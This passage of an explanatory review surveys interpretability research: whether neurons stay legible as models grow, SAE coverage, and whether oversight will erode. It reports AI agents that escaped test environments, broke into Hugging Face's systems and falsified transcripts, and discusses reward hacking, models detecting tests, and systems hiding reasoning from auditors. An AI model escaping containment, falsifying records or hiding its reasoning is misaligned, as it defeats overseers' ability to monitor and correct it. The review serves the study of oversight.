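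Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version has one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This suggests that neurons become more specific as the network grows. Leiphone reports that Cammarata told readers better-performing models are easier to interpret.

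In the most extreme test, Cammarata's team cut layer 3b, which signals cannot bypass, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were interpretable, with broader roles than before. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced 10 detectors for curves at different angles. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they have too few, this cut should have produced neurons too mixed to interpret.

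The result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features overlapped only when each was rare. Most photographs contain curves, so superposition theory also predicts little overlap in a layer that detects them. Repeating the test on rare concepts, such as individual people or places, would better distinguish the two theories.

### From image models to language models

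For language models, the essay compares new audits with discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic had scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new audits include a preliminary one of Qwen3-32B, which examines neuron "poles". A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both a positive and a negative role has two. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond weakly to closely related things. About 7% combine two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

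The tools and scoring rules changed along with the models, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much more legible the models have become. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how weak an activation the audit includes. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for sea voyages and steam engines, and counting those as separate jobs would make the neuron look less interpretable.

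Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3. This claim matters most for future systems but has the least support so far, because Goodfire's detailed technical study used a far smaller model. Cammarata presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

### Goodfire's study of one language model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

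A neuron in this kind of model computes its activation $a_i$ from the incoming numbers $x$ by multiplying two readings:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top x)\,(v_i^\top x)$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. The first reading acts as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative, so the neuron has two poles. The neuron then adds $a_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where the activation $a_i$ changes from token to token and the direction $d_i$ is fixed.

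Tigges and colleagues first tested whether a model's predictions depend mostly on a few neurons. On each forward pass (the computation that produces a prediction), they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. Under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.05, so halving the training compute raises loss by about 3.5%. Roughly speaking, then, removing the weak activations raises loss nearly as much as halving the training compute. The researchers call the effect on capabilities modest, but an auditor who ignores the weak activations still leaves out something that contributes to the model's performance.

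The team then traced what drives each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some neurons really are polysemantic, but the number of important modes was small. This definition differs from the usual one because texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in all of them.

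Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the activations token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after removing the neuron.
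- **Writing new text.** Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of the three. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even the description "places in the American West" is enough to distinguish passages that activate it from random ones. Distinguishing Colorado passages from passages about Utah would require a more specific description. Simulation is harder because the description must specify when the neuron fires and how strongly. The 73% is a share of the repairable damage rather than the total. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and 8 were repairable, the simulation would repair about 5.8 units. Writing new text tests the description on material that nobody used to form it, but the test can succeed even if the description omits a second pattern that the neuron responds to.

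The study is good evidence that short descriptions capture much of what individual neurons do in one model. It did not vary model size, so it cannot show whether neurons become easier or harder to interpret as models get larger.

### More neurons for each token

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first of these measurements on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep, whereas Goodfire had fixed the number of neurons to keep and measured the loss.

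In all four families of dense models, which don't use a mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
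|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Explaining a single prediction therefore means explaining more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is as clear as in a smaller one. Suppose 3% of neurons remain unexplained, the middle of Cammarata's range for Qwen3-32B. The smallest Gemma 3 would then use about 420 unexplained neurons on each token, and the largest would use about 8,600, roughly 20 times as many.

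In every model family, the increase is slower than the growth in parameters. It also doesn't measure difficulty directly, because the extra neurons may do similar jobs that one explanation could cover. The earlier circuit study found this pattern on a small scale, with the same algorithm running on more parts.

The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts chosen for each token, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to achieve the same loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

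The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in law whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert processes it.

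### Easy texts and hard texts

Any legibility score depends on the texts used to compute it. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers turned to interpretability largely to foresee problems in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that works on ordinary documents may not help there. testingthewaters suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

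It also lists texts on which to try Goodfire's methods:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the descriptions fail on such texts. But a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the dataset from which researchers drew their examples. Goodfire's detection test adds to the concern because it uses random text as the comparison, while a safety monitor has to distinguish jailbreaks from the harmless requests they often resemble.

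Better test data would also help researchers compare models of different sizes. Larger models can do things that smaller ones can't, but ordinary web text only sometimes requires those abilities. A neuron's description could be accurate on encyclopedia articles but wrong on a long mathematical proof. An average over web text would then hide a loss of interpretability on the tasks people build larger models for.

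### Labelling a neuron and explaining a computation

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, made the sharpest objection to Cammarata's essay. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The exchange appears in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*.

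Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons with a role someone can name. Explaining a computation also requires knowing how those roles combine to produce an answer. In the networks that add numbers on a 59-hour clock, for example, a researcher could correctly label every unit by its place on a circle and still not know whether the network used the Clock algorithm or the Pizza algorithm.

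Chris Potts of Stanford University objected that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Goodfire's technical study, published a few weeks later, provides evidence for the essay's claim in one model. Potts's second objection still holds to the extent that the hard part is how neurons work together.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift towards problems the team can work on directly and measure. A team that no longer aims to explain a network completely has less reason to change its plans when the parts turn out to be cleaner.

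Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said the news was neither unlimited nor a full solution. Cammarata also accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, offers some evidence on that question by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, the apostle John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

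In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Their individual labels were readable and generally named concepts related to the fact, but no small set of neurons contained the answer.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, came closer to explaining computations by building a method that traces circuits through neurons. They found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features. That weakens one reason for using SAEs, that circuits made of neurons would be too large to read. A sparse circuit is easier to examine than a dense one, but someone still has to work out what it computes.

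Neurons also avoid the problem of repeatability within one model, because every analysis starts from the same units, with no second network or seed involved. This advantage does not extend to a separately trained successor. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, individual neurons hardly correlated, while many SAE features did. Neurons are more promising for tracking a model through an update, because fine-tuning starts from the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

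The same post tested whether readable neurons are useful. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. None of these uses depends on a full explanation of the model. The results come from open models, not the largest commercial ones.

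### Training a model to be readable

In all these studies, researchers look for readable structure after training. Another approach is to require it during training and see what the trade-offs are. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Steerling is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens one block at a time.

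The team first needed a vocabulary of concepts. Their annotation system, Atlas, extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. They then placed a concept module between the main network and the final step that scores each possible token. In simplified form, the score for token $y$ is

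$$\ell_y = \sum_i c_i\, e_i^\top W_y + u^\top W_y + r^\top W_y$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of known concept $i$, $e_i$ is its direction, and $W_y$ is the list of numbers for token $y$. $u$ holds information that the listed concepts do not cover, and $r$ is the remainder. If a concept for legal language has a strength of 0.8 and the product $e_i^\top W_y$ is 2.5 for "plaintiff", the concept adds exactly 2.0 to that token's score. Setting the strength to 0 removes this contribution. An SAE can only approximate this breakdown because it reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

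Madsen and colleagues tested how much the concept module reduces performance by training diffusion models and ordinary models that generate text from left to right, each with and without the module, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They report that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The paired comparison is the better measure of the module's effect, since Steerling-8B also differed from those other models in its data and design.

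The interpretability metrics improved with compute. Larger models predicted the concepts in a text more accurately and separated known concepts from unknown ones more cleanly. In larger models, concepts also contributed more to each prediction relative to the remainder, and concept directions matched their human labels more closely.

The first improvement is the least surprising, because the model trains on the concept labels and larger models usually get better at what they train on. The share of the prediction that passes through concepts is more informative, because larger models could have relied more on the remainder. But a high share does not guarantee that a concept represents only what its label describes. Researchers studying earlier models of this type have found that a concept's strength can also carry information unrelated to its label.

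The breakdown is exact only for the last step. It shows that legal language raised the score of "plaintiff", but not how the main network classified the text as legal. The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model and would fall below 1% in a frontier-sized one. This keeps the overhead low but leaves a growing share of the network outside the part trained to be interpretable. The metrics show that the link between a model's concepts and its output can stay interpretable as the model grows, but they do not test whether the computation that produces those concepts also stays interpretable.

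OpenAI has tried to simplify the computation itself. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, rather than the great many it would in an ordinary transformer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The researchers then removed as much of a model as they could without losing its ability to do one simple task. In one example, the model has to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It first detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double. An attention step then finds that mark from the end of the text and copies its type, which determines the closing mark. This small circuit can do the task on its own, and the model fails if the researchers delete it.

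This fully explains a computation because it states the steps, and the deletion tests check that those steps are both sufficient and necessary. OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that, for the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense ones. Circuit size measures legibility better than the proportion of neurons with labels does, but small circuits for easy tasks do not show that hard tasks also have small ones.

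The paper estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same capability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger sparse models improve this tradeoff, so in this design size helps make circuits readable. But the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Steerling has 8 billion parameters.

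## Arguments and expert judgement that capable systems will be less readable

Researchers have mostly measured models' legibility using photographs and ordinary text, which people understand well. Pessimists about interpretability expect the main difficulty to come later, when models contain knowledge that people lack, or more knowledge than anyone can list.

### Concepts that people lack

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a curve, conjectured by the early interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that plots how readable models are against how capable they are. In this conjecture, very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they cannot yet represent the right concepts and use confused ones instead. A weak dog detector, for example, might rely on a mix of fur texture and grassy backgrounds. Readability recovers as models approach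 human ability and form clear concepts, then falls again as they surpass human ability and use increasingly alien concepts.

Later evidence on the recovery is mixed. In the human study of nine image models, people found newer networks no easier to predict than one from 2014, but Cammarata found readable neurons at every size of a single design. The final decline is the stage most relevant to future systems, and the case for it is mainly theoretical.

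*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, sets out that case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. There are many ways to divide the world into concepts, and people's ways are not always the most useful or the most accurate.
2. Training favours whatever concepts improve a system's performance.
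3. A system that surpasses people will therefore probably use some concepts that people lack.
4. Interpreting an internal pattern means recognising what it stands for, which is hard for someone who lacks the concept.

Interpretability will therefore explain less of what a system does as the system moves beyond human ability. The essay compares the auditor to people in the year 500 listening to a modern physicist explain electronics. It also considers why systems might not adopt new concepts, which take computation to develop and may be slow to use. For example, aiming a cannon doesn't require quantum mechanics. But the essay predicts that these drawbacks will matter less as systems become more advanced, and some advanced concepts make problems easier.

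According to the essay, more capable systems may still share some concepts with people. Once a system can identify dogs reliably, there may be no better way to recognise one than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. Physics has replaced most of its basic ideas since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has barely changed. The essay also predicts that systems will invent concepts for narrow purposes, much as people invented the pawn, which is defined by its role in a game rather than by its material. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the first premise fails for many everyday concepts, which is consistent with the essay's dog example.

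A study of chess tests the fourth premise. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that probes could still detect many human chess concepts in its activations. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero also had useful concepts that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

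They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers compared continuations that it preferred with ones that it judged worse. They looked for a direction, involving as few activations as possible, along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high:

$$v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-}$$

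Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse continuation. The researchers then discarded most candidates, keeping only directions that were both new and teachable. A direction counted as new only if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's own games than from human games. To test whether it was teachable, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating the concept, then checked whether that version chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.

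Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions for the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

This weakens the fourth premise, because the grandmasters seem to have learned unnamed concepts from worked examples, without a verbal definition. But four people are too few to establish how much they gained, and practice alone may account for some of the improvement. The teachability test also removed concepts that a weaker network could not learn, so the study is weak evidence of what share of alien concepts people could grasp. Chess is also a favourable case, because the whole board is visible and the grandmasters had spent their lives studying the game.

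An auditor may not need to understand the alien concepts, because deception and theft are human concepts that a system dealing with people has good reason to represent. Familiar concepts aren't enough, however, when the danger lies in an unfamiliar one. For example, an auditor might see that a system plans to build a device and expects its user to approve, but be unable to tell what the device does. The essay adds that a system could use such a gap to mislead people or hide its reasoning from them.

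### More features than anyone can catalogue

Interpretation could also fail because models contain too many concepts to catalogue, even if every concept were familiar. Larger models represent more rare facts, and an SAE needs a larger dictionary and more text to find a rare concept. If models acquire concepts faster than researchers can enlarge SAE dictionaries, the share of concepts left uncatalogued will grow with each generation.

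Amodei is optimistic about interpretability, but he says Anthropic believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet represent at most about 3% of its concepts. Adly Templeton and colleagues, who carried out that work in 2024, reported that Claude could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of around a billion working features.

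A small calculation shows how a dictionary can miss most concepts and still look good. Suppose a model has a billion concepts, and the $r$-th most common occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/r$, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. The $F$ most common concepts then account for about this share of all occurrences:

$$\frac{\ln F + 0.58}{\ln 10^9 + 0.58}$$

The share is 84% for 30 million features. A researcher who tested this dictionary on ordinary text would find it fairly complete, even though it lacked 97% of the concepts, including all the rarest.

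The SAE needed to close the gap grows quickly. An SAE with $F$ features for a layer with $n$ activations has about $2nF$ weights. If a new model has twice as many activations per layer and researchers want to find concepts ten times rarer, Templeton and colleagues' estimate implies that the SAE needs about ten times as many features, and so 20 times as many weights. A layer of the model typically grows only fourfold when its width doubles.

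These are illustrations, because nobody knows how fast the number of concepts grows with model size, and there may be no definite number. Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries split and combine features as well as adding new ones, so some of the apparent growth comes from the dictionaries themselves.

Researchers can also study a model without cataloguing all its concepts. They can use labelled examples of harmful requests to train a probe that detects such requests, but this works only for dangers that someone has already thought of. They can also describe the model's neurons. This task is finite because a model has a fixed number of neurons, although larger models use more of them on each token.

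### Whether a short explanation exists

A complete catalogue would be of little use if nobody could understand it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, argues that this problem may be unsolvable. People need short explanations, but an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and much of that complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation has to omit those cases, which are often where risks arise. If a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The commentary cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

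A counting argument makes part of this precise. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ different texts of at most $k$ bits. Out of $2^N$ models that all behave differently, the fraction that such texts can fully describe is therefore less than

$$\frac{2^{k+1}}{2^N} = 2^{\,k+1-N}$$

For a kilobyte of text and a terabyte of weights, $k$ is 8,000 and $N$ is 8 trillion, so the fraction is practically zero. Trained models are not a random sample of all possible models, and developers can often compress them considerably, but not by a factor of a billion.

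The argument rules out only a short and complete explanation of a whole model. Engineers understand large software systems without holding all the code in mind, because they can look up the part they need. Particular questions about a model can also have short answers. For example, whether a model represents that it is being tested is a yes-or-no question regardless of the model's size, though the answer may take a lot of work to find. OpenAI's sparse models show that complete explanations exist for at least some very simple tasks, such as closing a quotation.

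The commentary's better evidence is a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. The commentary recommends working from the top down instead, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then reading or changing those patterns. Its argument is therefore mainly against reverse-engineering, and is compatible with using probes and steering vectors.

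*The limited upside of interpretability* goes further and doubts that internal data can provide useful predictions of what an advanced system will do. It borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from research on complex systems. Suppose a fixed rule turns each state of a system into the next:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$$

A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is not irreducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the far future without simulating every day until then. The essay argues that ecosystems and brains are irreducible and that an advanced AI agent acting in the world probably would be too. The most efficient way to predict the agent would then be to run it in the same environment.

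A commenter named Erik replied that important facts may be easy to extract even if detailed predictions are not. For example, anyone who roughly knows how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that seems to check whether the model is still in a training environment, and then find that changing its result makes the model behave very differently. The essay's author agreed that some coarse predictions may be possible but remained somewhat pessimistic. The essay also quotes ecologists who say that people can often explain a complex system's behaviour in hindsight. Such explanations would be enough to investigate an incident, though not to prevent one.

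Running the agent is also a poorer substitute for interpretation than the essay suggests. Some environments are too dangerous to test in, and a simulation may not work if the model recognises it as one. Even if irreducibility made it hard to predict behaviour from internal states, behavioural tests could still be unreliable.

### Having AI systems do the interpreting

The most hopeful reply to all three arguments is that progress in AI will also produce AI systems that are better at interpreting models. Amodei relies on this reply when he describes how Anthropic used an AI system to label features. A person labelling one feature a minute would finish about 120,000 in a working year, so a billion features would take one person more than 8,000 years. A developer can divide the same task among as many copies of an AI system as it can afford to run.

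OpenAI published an early version of this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what each neuron responds to, based on passages marked with the neuron's activations. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Each explanation's score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's feedforward blocks. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

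In that project, explanations improved when a more capable model wrote them, but the method worked worse when the model under study was larger. Whether automated interpretation keeps up with larger models therefore depends on which effect is stronger. The accuracy of Goodfire's neuron descriptions for a much larger model is encouraging, but the two studies used different units, scoring and comparison texts, so they do not establish a trend.

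Good scores do not settle whether the descriptions are right, since even features from an untrained GPT-2 could receive good scores. One advantage of testing descriptions by how well they predict activations is that nobody has to trust the interpreter. A false description will usually predict badly, whether the system that wrote it was mistaken or dishonest. However, the quality of the texts used limits how reliable the test is.

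A billion accurate descriptions would still be too many for a person to read, so AI systems would also have to choose the ones that matter. Suppose that 100 features in a billion are relevant to a dangerous behaviour. A screening system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 relevant features and about 10 million irrelevant ones. Auditors would need further automated tests, such as steering with each flagged feature, and those tests would have to be far more accurate than the first screen.

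Automation helps least with concepts that people lack. An AI interpreter might fully understand such an alien concept but be unable to explain it in words a person would understand. It could teach by example, as in the AlphaZero study, but that required grandmasters to study the examples closely. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that alien concepts will prevent people from tracing a model's reasoning by hand, but will be less of a problem for methods that rely on AI systems to report or argue about what another system knows. People using those methods would depend on an account they could not fully check.

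### Amodei's forecast and the record since

In April 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei's optimism came from recent work on circuits and from an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei worried that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

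The 5-to-10-year forecast cannot be scored yet, but there has been real progress towards it. Google DeepMind's work on probes has reached Gemini, and Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when auditing Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while a model is running. All three tools have practical uses, but the probes look for one kind of problem that researchers already had in mind, whereas Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems.

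Other evidence suggests that the 2027 goal is still some way off. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes that assessment when discussing a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

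Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing, although they found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report did not use them either. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

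Henry concludes that nobody read the model's internals, which does not prove that doing so was impossible. That seems right, and it makes the incident limited evidence about the forecast, because nobody tried the tools on this model and watched them fail. But a reliable way to diagnose problems also has to be available when something goes wrong, and the published investigations of this incident relied on what the agents had written and done.

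### What 25 experts told the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, collected expert judgement on the wider question of whether it will get harder to audit and monitor AI systems and to investigate incidents. The resulting paper, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), draws on 25 interviews with people from leading AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities, as well as a literature review and the team's own analysis. It examines five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations and circuits, the form in which it stores memories, and training that makes it more honest. It concludes that today's oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

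UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the study, describes readable internal states as one of the properties that present systems happen to have and later ones may not. According to the study, methods that use access to internal states are a promising backstop but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. They have a role in experimental audits but, apart from simple tools such as probes, are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

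Taylor, the lead author, was personally less pessimistic about the present. Researchers can usually find a hidden goal they have given a model if the model is aware of it, for example by examining the model's internals. Goals the model is unaware of are much harder to find. Taylor suspects that researchers are "playing on easy-mode today" compared with what may come.

The study identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates the likelihood and severity of each. These ratings are the authors' own judgements, not the results of a poll of the 25 experts. "Likely" means the authors see a 55% to 75% chance that a problem will reach its stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The ratings explicitly exclude systems far beyond human ability, so they do not apply to the last part of Olah's curve, where the alien-concepts argument is strongest.

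The authors admit that each path is uncertain, but think the evidence taken together makes some loss of oversight likely. The number of paths supports this only if they are fairly independent. With twenty independent paths that each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would occur would be

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If all twenty depended on the same event, the chance would be 10%. The real paths are probably partly dependent, since several follow from developers scaling up training or changing how models store information. Each path would usually damage only one kind of oversight, so an 88% chance of some damage would be much less serious than an 88% chance of losing oversight altogether.

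The experts disagreed about how much future models will use non-human concepts, how much that would matter, and whether models will come to reason in hidden internal states instead of text. This disagreement is informative because if people with access to unpublished work at leading developers had all expected non-human concepts, or all dismissed them, that would have been some reason to think there was evidence outsiders had not seen.

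Interviews are good for finding mechanisms that the literature has missed and questions that divide specialists, but they are much weaker for estimating probabilities. The 25 interviewees were chosen for their knowledge of oversight, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers, and people who work on a risk may take it more seriously than others do. They also read the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent judgements would be, and none of them has worked with the future systems in question.

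Developers could also make access to internal states less useful by training on what it shows. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that training a model to give a clean internal reading may change the reading without changing the behaviour. AISI's study recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training so that they remain an independent check. It also recommends that developers track how internal representations shift and report when a property they rely on for safety begins to weaken. Taylor would like researchers to measure whether concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether this makes it harder to build interpretability tools for the finished model.

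AISI has since begun to replace some of this judgement with measurements. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make agents easier to monitor, using AISI's pre-release tests of new models. By December 2026, many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. This supports the May study's general forecast, but it is only indirect evidence about whether internal states are becoming less readable, because the monitoring mostly relies on an agent's actions and written reasoning.

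## Whether reasoning is moving from written text into internal activations

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. As long as that text reflects how a model reaches its answers, people can oversee much of its reasoning without looking inside the network. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. If less of the reasoning appears in the text, investigators have to get more of the explanation from the activations. Features that change between model versions then become a bigger problem, because investigators need a dictionary or probe that works on the current version.

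Every language model already does some reasoning in its activations, since that is how it chooses each word. Future models could differ in how much they can work out between one written word and the next, and in how much of that capacity they use.

### Counting the steps between words

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through the layers once, from first to last. A late layer can return a result to the early layers only by influencing which token comes next, since that token is then processed from the first layer. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow therefore has to pass through text. Tomek Korbak and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring.

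Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit of elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the depth, so adding four numbers has a depth of two, because both pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together.

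Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The total depth is 9. A different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, so the formal definition takes the shallowest one:

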